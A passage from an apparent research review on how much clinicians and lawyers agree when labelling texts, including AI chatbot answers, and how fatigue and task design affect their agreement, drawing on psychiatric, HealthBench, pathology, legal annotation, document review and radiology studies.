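
Rater C's exceptions also suggest that the rater read the answers. An average of 2.13 implies that the 28 answers that did not get a 2 averaged about 3.6. Someone clicking without reading would have had little reason to give 28 answers much higher marks. Jafari and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can check whether those are the answers in which the chatbot identified itself as an AI.

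Two of the paper's statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so about 92% of the answers that Rater A scored 4 would have received a 2 from Rater C even if their scores were unrelated. The actual figure was 96%, which the team presents as a sign of fundamentally different standards. The team also treats the negative Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries, −0.203, as evidence of structured disagreement, though any consistent gap between raters lowers alpha, whatever its cause. If two people scored the answers without reading them, one always choosing 4 and the other always choosing 2, alpha would be close to −1.

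The paper describes the direction of the harm scales in two contradictory ways. In the descriptions that the psychiatrists saw beside each answer, 5 is the safest score, meaning no foreseeable harm, but in the discussion of the results, higher scores mean more harm. Using the second direction, the team concludes that Rater C, with averages of 4.73 and 4.78, saw the answers as both more dangerous and less helpful than the other two raters did, and calls this a "unified clinical framework".

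The descriptions beside the answers are almost certainly right. If 5 meant the greatest harm, all three psychiatrists would have placed the average answer near the level where death or irreversible injury is likely, and the paper's overall averages, which pool all eight factors, would make no sense. With 5 as the safest score, Rater C found the answers safer than either colleague did but marked them down on empathy and boundaries. A psychiatrist could reasonably hold that view, since an answer can be both harmless and impersonal, but the paper attributes a different view to Rater C. Rater B was the strictest on harm, even though Rater B's stated priority was keeping people engaged and Rater A's was safety.

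The low correlations also partly reflect the choice of answers. The answers came from four capable models whose average scores were mostly between 3.5 and 4.5, so they differed little in quality. Each psychiatrist's score was typically only about half a point from the mean of all three psychiatrists' scores. If the team had included some plainly bad answers, the correlations would probably have been higher, even with the psychiatrists rating in the same way.

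One pattern in the scores does suggest that raters were saving effort. Severity and likelihood of harm are separate questions, yet their scores correlated at 0.914, and Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901. Jafari and colleagues interpret the correlation between the harm scores as a sign that experts judge risk as a whole. But each psychiatrist had to give 2,880 scores, which would take about 18 hours at three minutes an answer, and giving similar scores based on one overall impression would save a lot of time.

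The paper doesn't report the rating order, session lengths or pay, so readers cannot tell whether the copying grew as the work went on. Eight of the ten most disputed answers have record numbers between 31 and 105, out of 360. This is weak evidence, but if the psychiatrists rated the records in order, most of the largest disagreements came early, before much fatigue could have built up.

### Two physicians per case in HealthBench

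Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed a far larger dataset of 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians in OpenAI's HealthBench. In each of the 29,511 cases, physicians judged whether a model's answer met one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a judgment, and overall the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Differences in individual strictness explain 2.4% of the variation in physicians' labels, a much smaller share than among the psychiatrists. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a handful of unusually harsh or lenient physicians can't be the main cause. Careless physicians still could be, because one who guessed and happened to pass about 77% of answers would look as strict as everyone else.

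Strictness and the criterion (15.8%) leave 81.8% of the variance unexplained, a residual that mixes noise with real differences between answers. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and this rate can be used to separate the two. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement between physicians makes up about 61% of it and real differences between cases about 39%. Subtracting strictness from the first share leaves about 59% for pattern and occasion noise. Subtracting the criterion from the second leaves about 23% for differences between answers judged on the same criterion.

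#### Missing facts and implied points

Vague or incomplete questions caused some of the disagreement between physicians. Physicians had separately labelled some of the HealthBench questions by whether they involved uncertainty and where it came from. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out facts, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty.

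This can happen because raters have to picture the person behind the message, and as Rater B in the psychiatrists' study said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If a parent doesn't mention whether a coughing baby has a fever, one physician may picture a well baby and another a sick one, and they will judge the same reassuring answer differently. Supplying the missing facts might therefore prevent some disagreements, but the effect is limited, since the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

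More surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to how much physicians agreed. Physicians who disagree about a treatment may still agree that a good answer includes a caveat that the evidence is unclear. The finding is also evidence against the common assumption that experts disagree mainly because medicine is hard.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares 82,500 paired decisions by two groups of physicians on answers from 11 models. It scores their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Agreement was below 0.6 in 5 to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, and in over 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The low-scoring cases often involved plausible answers that implied something important without stating it, such as when to go to the emergency department or who shouldn't take a drug.

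When an AI answer implies a warning without stating it, rested physicians can disagree over whether that is good enough. Ratings can also differ because a tired physician stops reading before working out that the warning is there.

### Clinicians who judged the same case twice

No HealthBench physician judged a case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 59% comes from lasting differences between physicians and how much from occasion noise, the variation in one physician's judgments of the same case at different times. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20 to 40% of their residual. They base this on a study in which 49 pathologists from eight US states diagnosed 60 breast biopsies, then diagnosed them again at least nine months later.

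| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with other pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier diagnoses of atypia 47% of the time and with one another's 57% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that about 80% of the disagreement on atypia was occasion noise, meaning variation in the same person's judgment from one occasion to another, rather than fixed differences in outlook. The same calculation gives 70 to 76% for the other three diagnoses. If HealthBench physicians behaved like these pathologists, occasion noise would account for more of their disagreement than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest.

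The biopsy results suggest that when a study collects each judgment only once, raters' inconsistency can look like a difference between schools of thought. Three pathologists who had read the slides once would often have disagreed about atypia, and they could probably have defended their diagnoses well in interviews, even though many of the same pathologists would have given a different answer the following year. This concern applies to factors such as correctness, where the psychiatrists' averages were closer together but they still disagreed about individual answers. It applies less to Rater C's 332 low marks for boundaries, which are too regular to be passing changes of mind.

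Occasion noise has many causes besides fatigue. A well-rested pathologist can read the same borderline slide differently on different occasions, and pathologists may change their practice over nine months. Clear rules seem to reduce this noise. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists judged whether the level of a protein in lung tumour samples passed fixed cut-offs, then judged the same 15 samples again on a second day. Their first and second readings agreed 95.9% of the time at the 1% cut-off and 91.4% at the 50% cut-off. These conditions favoured agreement, because the pathologists had just trained on the rule and some may have remembered the samples.

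Fewer studies have reviewers rate the same AI answers twice. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* reports agreement for two reviewers who checked chatbots' advice on nerve pain in the lower back against clinical guidelines. Each reviewer's kappa with their own ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.0, and kappa between the reviewers ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. For five of the six chatbots, both reviewers agreed more with themselves than with each other, which suggests some lasting difference between them. But the comparison between reviewers used only nine clinical questions per chatbot, too few to estimate with any precision how much a reviewer's ratings vary from one occasion to the next.

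### Narrower questions

Clinicians agree much more when they check for specific things. VERA-MH, the mental health company Spring Health's test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, gives a rough before-and-after comparison. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations on five broad dimensions, such as whether the chatbot took appropriate action. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The team blamed limited training and rating options that were hard to tell apart.

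For the next trial, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, replaced the broad judgments with a form of 30 specific items. Clinicians checked, for example, whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, and fixed rules converted their answers into ratings. After training, six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 ratings, or 17%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

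The specific items probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because the second trial also had more training, different conversations, fewer raters and feedback after every 30 conversations. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared company culture may have raised their agreement. Rating was also part of their regular jobs, so their motives may differ from those of a physician who rates answers in the evening and is paid for each one.

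The new form's specific items make most labels more consistent, but they can also make a single mistake by a tired rater more serious. The worst item decides the rating for a whole dimension, so overlooking one sentence can turn "best practice" into "high potential for harm" or the reverse. Of the 229 disagreements, 63 were between these two opposite ratings, more than any other combination.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied AI answers to people with psychosis. They reduced safety to seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer validates a delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters without clinical training judged 64 answers on all seven questions and agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

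That last detail changes what the high figure means, because the contested clinical judgments had already been settled when three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists advised on the questions. One question counts any practical advice other than a referral as a fault, but the psychiatrists' scale in the study by Jafari and colleagues gives its top mark for practical help to a tailored plan with concrete steps. Raters could agree almost perfectly under either rule, and their agreement would show only that they applied it in the same way, not that psychiatrists in general accept it.

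A yes-or-no format doesn't ensure agreement by itself. HealthBench also uses yes-or-no criteria, but its physicians disagreed far more often than raters with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 or 0.80 would. Part of the reason may be that many of its criteria require an evaluation, such as whether something is appropriate, and not only a check that a statement is present. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the wording, and about 70% of the criteria were classified as value-laden. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more value-laden wording, but this wording was one of a set of features that together explained only about 1% of the variation. The small teams in the suicide and psychosis studies also practised on the criteria beforehand, which may matter as much as the wording.

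### Signs of fatigue in agreement data

Comparing the same raters' agreement on different questions is more informative about fatigue than comparing studies, because a rater's tiredness carries over from one question to the next. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct and how difficult the questions were. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.60 on correctness and 0.21 on difficulty. The gap was wider in *Influence of medical educational background on the diagnostic quality of ChatGPT‐4 responses*, where raters of ChatGPT-4's output had an intraclass correlation of 0.98 on diagnostic ranking, 0.39 on clarity and 0.15 on terminology.

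General exhaustion would have lowered agreement on all of these questions, so it can't explain why agreement was higher on some than on others. More likely, clarity and difficulty are matters of taste, and ChatGPT-4's terminology varied too little for raters to find differences. Fatigue could still have a selective effect if raters saved their remaining effort for the question that seemed most important.

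A simple calculation shows how much carelessness would produce the lowest figures. Suppose each rater labels a share *f* of items without reading them, but keeps the usual mix of labels. Two raters then both read only (1 − *f*)² of the items, and agreement beyond chance is multiplied by that fraction. Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists' alpha was 0.147. For alpha to fall that low from the 0.77 in the second VERA-MH trial, each psychiatrist would have had to score about 56% of the items without reading them. That is hard to believe of three specialists who could explain their scores in detail. Less carelessness would be enough if each psychiatrist had a different default score for unread items, because consistent differences between raters lower alpha faster than random scoring does.

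The HealthBench data give a rough upper limit on random slips. Physicians split on 13.2% of the cases without uncertainty. If one physician's slip caused every split, each physician would have mislabelled about 7% of the cases. The true rate of independent slips should be lower, since some splits must have other causes. But this figure doesn't count mistakes that two physicians share, such as passing the same fluent but dangerous answer. It is also an average, so physicians could have made no slips in the first three quarters of the labels and mislabelled 28% of the last quarter.

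Only the second VERA-MH trial tracked agreement as the work went on. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Because the later figures include the earlier conversations, agreement in the second and third batches must have been about 0.75. By the formula above, blind labelling of about 4% of items could explain that drop, but so could chance, since the margins of error overlap widely. Each batch also came from a different chatbot, and the team gave the clinicians feedback between batches. The trial is therefore some evidence against a large decline over the whole project. It provides little evidence about whether agreement falls late in a long session, because each clinician rated only 10 to 20 conversations per batch and the published account gives no session times. Bentley and colleagues ran each automated judge five times to test its self-consistency,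 which was between 0.92 and 0.98, but they did not repeat any conversations for the clinicians.

*CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers, comes closer to the right design. Its experts judged some items twice, and the researchers recorded the experts' confidence and how many seconds each question and answer took. However, they report the time as an average, so readers cannot tell from it whether experts sped up or became careless as they went on.

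To detect fatigue, researchers would need those records in the order the experts worked, with some repeats placed early and others late. Even without repeats, timestamps would help settle the argument over Rater C. The 28 higher marks for boundaries should be spread throughout the work if the psychiatrist was applying a principle to answers in random order, but most should come near the start if clicking 2 had become a habit.

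## How far lawyers agree when they label legal texts

Lawyers' agreement on labels varies at least as widely as clinicians', with kappas and alphas from about 0.2 to 0.95. As in medicine, agreement depends a lot on what the raters have to decide. Legal scholars have a theory of why trained people disagree about borderline cases, and researchers have re-examined conflicting decisions in litigation to see whether they were simply mistakes. Most of the texts were court decisions, contracts and company emails, so the findings apply only partly to AI answers.

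### Clear cases and doubtful ones

French courts often apply a rule of the Civil Code without citing its number, which makes those decisions hard to find with a keyword search. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for software that looks for these hidden citations. Three of the paper's authors, all trained in French civil law, supplied the labels. Two of them independently read 1,015 pairs, each consisting of an article of the Code and a passage of about 50 words from a court decision, and judged whether the passage applied the article. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.33. The third decided the 339 pairs on which they disagreed.

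About half of the disagreement arose because one rater said yes more often than the other (level noise). One said yes to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%, so they had to disagree on at least 173 pairs. In the remaining 166 disagreements, each rater said yes half the time.

Floro and colleagues relate the splits to an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that a general legal term has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra, or doubtful edge, where competent people can disagree about whether it applies. In his best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car.

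A court can simply state that a rule applies in a clear case, but in a doubtful one it has to work through the facts, so the sentence that decides the point may read like plain description. In one disputed pair, a company argued that power failures excused it from its side of a contract, and the court found no proof that the power had been off the whole time. One rater read this as a finding of fact. The second rater thought the court was applying the Code's rule that a party may withhold performance only if the other side's failure is serious enough, and the third rater agreed with the second.

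That outcome was unusual. The third rater answered "no" in 92.6% of the disputes, most often because the passage only described facts or a party's claims. Based on the published totals, this rater agreed with the stricter colleague on 240 of the 256 pairs where that colleague had said no, but on only 9 of the 83 where that colleague had said yes. The third rater therefore usually sided with whichever colleague had said "no". If most of the disputed passages were in the penumbra, a more even split would be likelier. It seems more likely that the third rater applied a strict rule that the first two raters did not both follow, although a default label of "no" would produce the same pattern.

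Software also did worse on the disputed pairs. The best combination of models wrongly reported a hidden citation in 66 pairs, 45 of which the raters had disputed. Some concentration was expected, because this error can occur only where the final label is "no", and 56% of those pairs were disputed. Even among those pairs, the error rate was 14.3% for disputed pairs and 8.4% for the rest. The models were no less confident on the disputed pairs, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was about twice as large there. Some of these errors may come from the answer key, because for every disputed pair that a model wrongly labeled "yes", one of the first two raters had also chosen "yes".

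OpenAI's o3 model had selected all 1,015 pairs as probable hidden citations, which left few easy negatives. When the raters labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the first two agreed on 98, so they could evidently apply the question consistently when the answer was clear. This is weaker evidence that they read carefully, because the final label was always "no" and a rater who gave that answer without reading would have done just as well.

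### Differences in strictness and differences in the law

Differences in strictness also explain much of the disagreement in a test of compliance with the EU's AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems. Six raters, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three raters per excerpt. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, just under the usual minimum of 0.67.

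One of the six raters scored 0.92 points low on average and another 0.60 points high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid dropping raters after seeing the results. Instead of dropping such raters, a developer could subtract each rater's average leaning from their scores, which would preserve the differences the rater saw between systems.

That correction would not resolve the widest split, in which three raters scored a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 against the Act's article on risk management. The two known leanings total only about 1.5 points, so they can't explain a gap of 4. The benchmark uses the median, which is 5, so a language model that gave a score near 1 would count as badly wrong. If the rater who gave the 1 was the only one to notice a real defect, using the median discards the most useful of the three labels.

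*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison, because the same people judged the same texts under different rules. Three volunteers judged whether each of 100 tweets, which paid members of the public had already labelled hateful, could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and UK law. The volunteers were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate with a master's degree in European law. Their average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law.

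All three volunteers gave the same answer on 52 tweets under Greek law and on 67 under each of the other laws. Different rates of "yes" answers don't explain the gap, since the three together said yes about a quarter of the time under each law. Tiredness could have produced the gap only if it affected the labelling under Greek law most, for example because the volunteers tended to leave that law until last.

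The three volunteers had some reason to be tired, since each spent about three hours studying the laws and seven hours judging the tweets, at roughly a minute and a half per decision. Many decisions depended on whether a tweet incited violence, which is hard to tell from a single message without context. For a tweet that called for mass deportation and used the hashtag #BuildThatWall, two volunteers thought the motive was not necessarily racial. The third considered the date and the political climate and judged that the tweet could be prosecuted. The instructions didn't specify whether raters should consider such background, so better instructions could have prevented this disagreement even if the raters had been no more careful.

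### What separates easy legal labels from hard ones

Agreement can be much higher on other legal tasks. For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students in legal linguistics label about 290,000 sentences from Hong Kong criminal judgments. The students gave each sentence one of 26 labels for its role in the judgment, such as a charge, a party's argument or the final ruling. On the 10% of sentences that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.8.

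The students had trained until they matched more than 80% of the labels in a reference set. They met to discuss unusual cases, kept a group chat open throughout and took borderline sentences to senior experts. Their training probably raised agreement, as would any discussion of a shared sentence before both students had chosen a label. The choice of texts also raised agreement, because Xuan and colleagues labelled whole judgments, including many routine sentences, while the French team worked on pairs chosen to be difficult.

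In the Czech study *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), Koref, Held and colleagues had four law students and the doctoral student who led them mark eight kinds of argument in 272 supreme court decisions. Although the same trained people read the same paragraphs, their agreement (alpha) was about 0.95 for citations of earlier cases and about 0.20 for arguments from practical consequences.

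| Study | What raters had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korre and colleagues | Could this tweet be prosecuted under Greek law? | 0.19 (kappa) |
| Koref and colleagues | Does the court argue from practical consequences? | 0.20–0.21 (alpha) |
| Floro and colleagues | Does the passage apply this article without naming it? | 0.33 (kappa) |
| Korre and colleagues | Could this tweet be prosecuted under UK law? | 0.43 (kappa) |
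| Marino and colleagues | How likely is this AI system to comply with the Act? | 0.65 (alpha) |
| Xuan and colleagues | What role does this sentence play in the judgment? | 0.8 (kappa) |
| Koref and colleagues | Does the court cite earlier cases? | 0.94–0.95 (alpha) |

The measures differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the questions near the bottom mostly concern something visible on the page, such as a case name or the wording of a ruling, while those near the top require raters to infer what a court was doing or how broadly a law applies. Even the Hong Kong students struggled most when they had to make inferences, such as whether a lawyer's statement was a neutral assertion or an admission on the client's behalf.

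Korre and colleagues describe an earlier German project that found the same difference within a single task. Its raters reached kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 on which group a post targeted and what kind of conduct it involved, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable. Splitting a legal question into parts can therefore produce consistent labels for the parts while raters still disagree almost as much as before on the final judgment.

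Koref and colleagues revised their definitions over more than 200 pilot decisions, adding examples and flowcharts, but saw only modest gains on the hardest Czech labels. They report that clear mistakes were rare and that most disagreements had good reasons on both sides. However, they were judging their own raters, and a plausible argument for a label doesn't prove that the rater had it in mind.

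### Unpaid attorneys and missing figures

Raters' motivation varies as much as their tasks do, and readers can see its effect in few legal projects. For ACORD, a test of software that finds contract clauses for lawyers to reuse, Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) used 12 experienced attorneys who worked without pay and ten students who earned $20 to $35 an hour. Two attorneys and a student scored each clause from 1 to 5 against a four-page rubric. People rated only about 3,500 of the data set's over 126,000 scored pairs of queries and clauses. The team added the rest automatically as irrelevant.

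When scores were more than two stars apart, or raters disagreed about whether a clause was relevant at all, a panel of three to six attorneys reviewed them and brought the scores closer together. About 21% of ratings needed this review. That figure leaves out some real differences, because scores of 3 and 5 counted as agreement even though the rubric describes a 3 as a clause with defects and a 5 as exemplary. It is also not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with a kappa.

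The attorneys volunteered through a nonprofit, so they may have cared about the result more than hired raters would. But Wang and colleagues put the going rate for their time at $550 an hour, and the opportunity-cost account of fatigue predicts that people with such valuable alternatives will lose patience sooner. Comparing the attorneys' scores with the students' would not show whether either effect occurred, because the two groups differed in experience as well as pay.

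Many legal data sets come with no agreement figure. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed how researchers label legal texts for machine learning and found that every data set in the review had been stripped of all traces of disagreement. The accompanying papers often gave little information about how the final labels were decided. Citing that review, Koref and colleagues add that many legal studies use a single annotator or don't report agreement. According to *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023), all earlier work on explaining predicted case outcomes relied on one expert's annotations. Published figures probably make lawyers look more consistent than they are, because a team with poor agreement has a reason to leave the figure out.

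The gap matters most where lawyers grade AI answers directly. To choose an automated judge for *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three legal experts grade each answer in a sample. On legal consultations, the experts' grades had a correlation of 0.86 with Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.47 with GPT-5.1's. The main text gives no figure for agreement among the experts, so readers can't tell whether a second lawyer would have agreed with them more or less closely than Gemini did. The high correlation suggests that the experts' grades were not mostly noise, since a model would be very unlikely to match random grades so closely.

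### Lawyers who review documents for litigation

Document review is the nearest legal equivalent to long shifts of rating AI answers. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other, which must hand over those that are "responsive", or relevant to the request. Teams of lawyers may read tens of thousands of emails and files and mark each one responsive or not.

*Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (Barnett and Godjevac, 2011) analyses the results of a test in which a company trying to choose a supplier had seven teams of lawyers review the same 28,000 documents. Counting each email and its attachments as one unit, all seven teams gave the same label to only 43% of units. The share that each team marked responsive ranged from 23% to 54%. The company had hoped to use the labels from two of the teams, which came from outside law firms,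 as a standard. It concluded that neither team was accurate enough, and it never chose a winner.

The strictest and most inclusive teams disagreed mostly about how relevant a unit had to be to count as responsive. They disagreed on 34.5% of the units, and 31 percentage points of that follow solely from the difference in how often each team marked units responsive. The inclusive team rejected only about 7% of the units the strict team had marked responsive. Barnett and Godjevac conclude that relevance is a matter of degree, and that lawyers could not become much more consistent without disproportionate time and expense.

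Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that low agreement does not imply a lack of right answers. To show this, they gave 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges in the field, a page with 25 letter Ts and asked them to identify, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every case, so each T had a correct answer. Agreement between pairs of participants ranged from 12% to 100%, and accuracy from 48% to 96%.

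They then studied real documents from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search-technology trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Reviewers followed written guidelines to label documents against seven mock requests. Teams testing search software could appeal against any label. Senior lawyers who knew the subjects decided the appeals, and reversed 28.8% of the "responsive" labels and 2.6% of the "non-responsive" ones.

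The second figure looks reassuring only because most documents were irrelevant. The first reviewers missed 1,100 (22%) of the 4,934 documents in the reviewed sample that were finally labeled responsive. Similarly, a physician checking a long run of mostly safe AI answers can miss a sizable share of the unsafe ones and still have a reassuring overall figure.

Grossman and Cormack themselves examined a random sample of the documents whose labels had been reversed. They judged more than 90% to be clearly responsive or clearly not, and fewer than 10% to be arguable. In the clear cases, either the first reviewer or the senior lawyer had made a mistake. For example, one request asked for documents about the destruction of evidence, and they thought a document containing the phrase "rip it to shreds" was clearly unrelated.

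This is the most direct evidence that lawyers' disagreements can come more from error than from real doubt, but it probably overstates the share of error. The software teams chose which labels to appeal, and they had reason to choose labels that looked plainly wrong. The sample also contained only successful appeals, so it left out doubtful documents on which the senior lawyer had upheld the first label. Two people who agree that a document is clear may also share a view that other lawyers would dispute.

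The two litigation studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the TREC trial, a senior lawyer had written guidelines on what counted as relevant and had the final word, so a reviewer who disagreed with that lawyer about relevance was wrong by definition. The seven teams in the company's trial had a manual and a few hours of training, but no single authority whose decisions were final for all of them. When one person has the final word, some differences of opinion are counted as errors. This makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that the person's judgment of relevance is right.

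Reviewers can also make errors without being careless. The senior lawyers reversed 60% of the "responsive" labels on a request about a specialised kind of commodity deal, but only 2.5% on a request about fantasy football. The gap is so large probably because the reviewers misunderstood the commodity request, not because they were tired, so a break would not have helped them.

Researchers still disagree about whether lawyers' review is worth having. In 2020, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues reported that attorneys significantly improve the set of documents a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack alleged a material error in that finding, and the team defended it in *Humans Against the Machines*.

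### No measure of fatigue

Neither litigation study measured speed, order or fatigue, or followed reviewers' decisions through the day, as researchers have done with parole judges. Neither had a reviewer judge the same document twice, so there is no figure for self-consistency. Such data can be collected on legal texts, since annotators labelled the same texts twice for *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*.

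The seven-team trial would have been well suited to testing for fatigue, but Barnett and Godjevac analysed only the final labels. Reviewers received random batches of about 100 documents and had to finish one before requesting the next, so later batches were no harder on average than earlier ones. The task also had an obvious default label, "non-responsive", which spared reviewers the legal privilege check that responsive documents required. If fatigue made reviewers save effort, the share they marked responsive should have fallen from batch to batch.

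The Hong Kong project ran even longer, with ten students each labelling about 29,000 sentences over eight months. The reported kappa of 0.8 covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether agreement changed over time.

The Czech project comes closest to showing whether agreement depends on the order of labelling, because Koref and colleagues report agreement separately for two parts of the work. Averaged over the eight kinds of argument, alpha was 0.63 in the first part and 0.61 in the second. It rose for four kinds and fell for the other four, with the largest drop, from 0.54 to 0.28, for arguments from the wording of a law. If the second part came later, this is some evidence against a general decline in agreement over the six weeks of labelling. These figures can't be used to detect a decline within a single day, because each part combines labels from the beginnings and ends of many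 working sessions.

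## Fatigue in clinicians and judges: laboratory tests and work records

To detect a decline within a working day, researchers need to know the time of each judgment and, ideally, the right answer. Radiology offers both, because software logs every decision and a biopsy or a later illness shows which ones were wrong. The work also resembles rating AI answers in some ways, since a radiologist sits at a screen and judges one case after another, most of them unremarkable. Nurses, primary care doctors and judges leave similar records, but these usually don't show which decisions were right.

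### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 20 qualified radiologists and 20 residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Each person looked for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Half of the examinations showed a fracture. Average accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen case with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without one, so readers ranked 11.5% of such pairs wrongly before work and 14.8% after it. In the rational inattention model, that drop corresponds to a rise of about 17% in λ, the effort that attention takes.

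Krupinski (2014), in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, also reports eye-tracking results for some of the images. Late in the day, readers took longer to first look at a fracture, whether or not they went on to report it. Because their search had slowed, their lower accuracy was probably not just due to caring less. The working day averaged about eight hours, according to HealthLeaders Media, and the team suspected that longer days would do more harm.

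In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues gave 22 radiologists and 22 residents a similar test with 100 short sequences of chest CT images, half of which showed a small lump in the lung. Accuracy again fell after a day's work. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, while the senior radiologists showed no such drop. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that residents also declined more in the fracture study. Experience may protect against fatigue by reducing the effort the task takes, but groups of about 20 are too small to establish how much.

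Losing a night's sleep seems to reduce radiologists' accuracy far more than a day's work does. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an experiment in which 12 radiologists read bone X-rays once during the day and once after an overnight shift, and the area under the curve fell from 0.926 to 0.806. Another 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at finding major fractures on CT as 20 rested colleagues from earlier experiments (0.945 against 0.944). Many of these studies included fatigue questionnaires, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out that the researchers did not check whether the most tired readers made the most mistakes.

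### A single sitting

A day's work strains people differently from an hour of repetitive searching. Research on the vigilance decrement, the gradual decline in spotting rare targets, began with radar operators in the Second World War. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after about 30 minutes.

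Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for the same pattern in six older laboratory studies of radiology, including both of Krupinski's. They estimated how sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases that readers catch) and specificity (the share of normal cases that they correctly clear) changed over a session.

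| Images in one session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone examinations | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |

The most striking result came from the CT study, in which sensitivity fell by 41 points over 100 cases. Readers gave the lowest possible suspicion score to 10% of the scans with a lump in the first 25 cases and to 41% in the last 25. A single sitting apparently impaired performance much more than the full day's work that the experiment was designed to test.

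The CT result probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic, because the scans scrolled past at a preset speed and a reader whose attention lapsed for a moment could miss the lump. The study also used only a few case orders, so harder cases may have fallen late in the session. Only the fracture study gave each reader a separate random order. Its readers caught about as many fractures as before and raised far fewer false alarms.

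### A million mammograms

Work records from English breast screening show a similar fall in false alarms. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. They counted how many cases each expert had read since their last break, treating any 20 minutes without a decision entered as a break.

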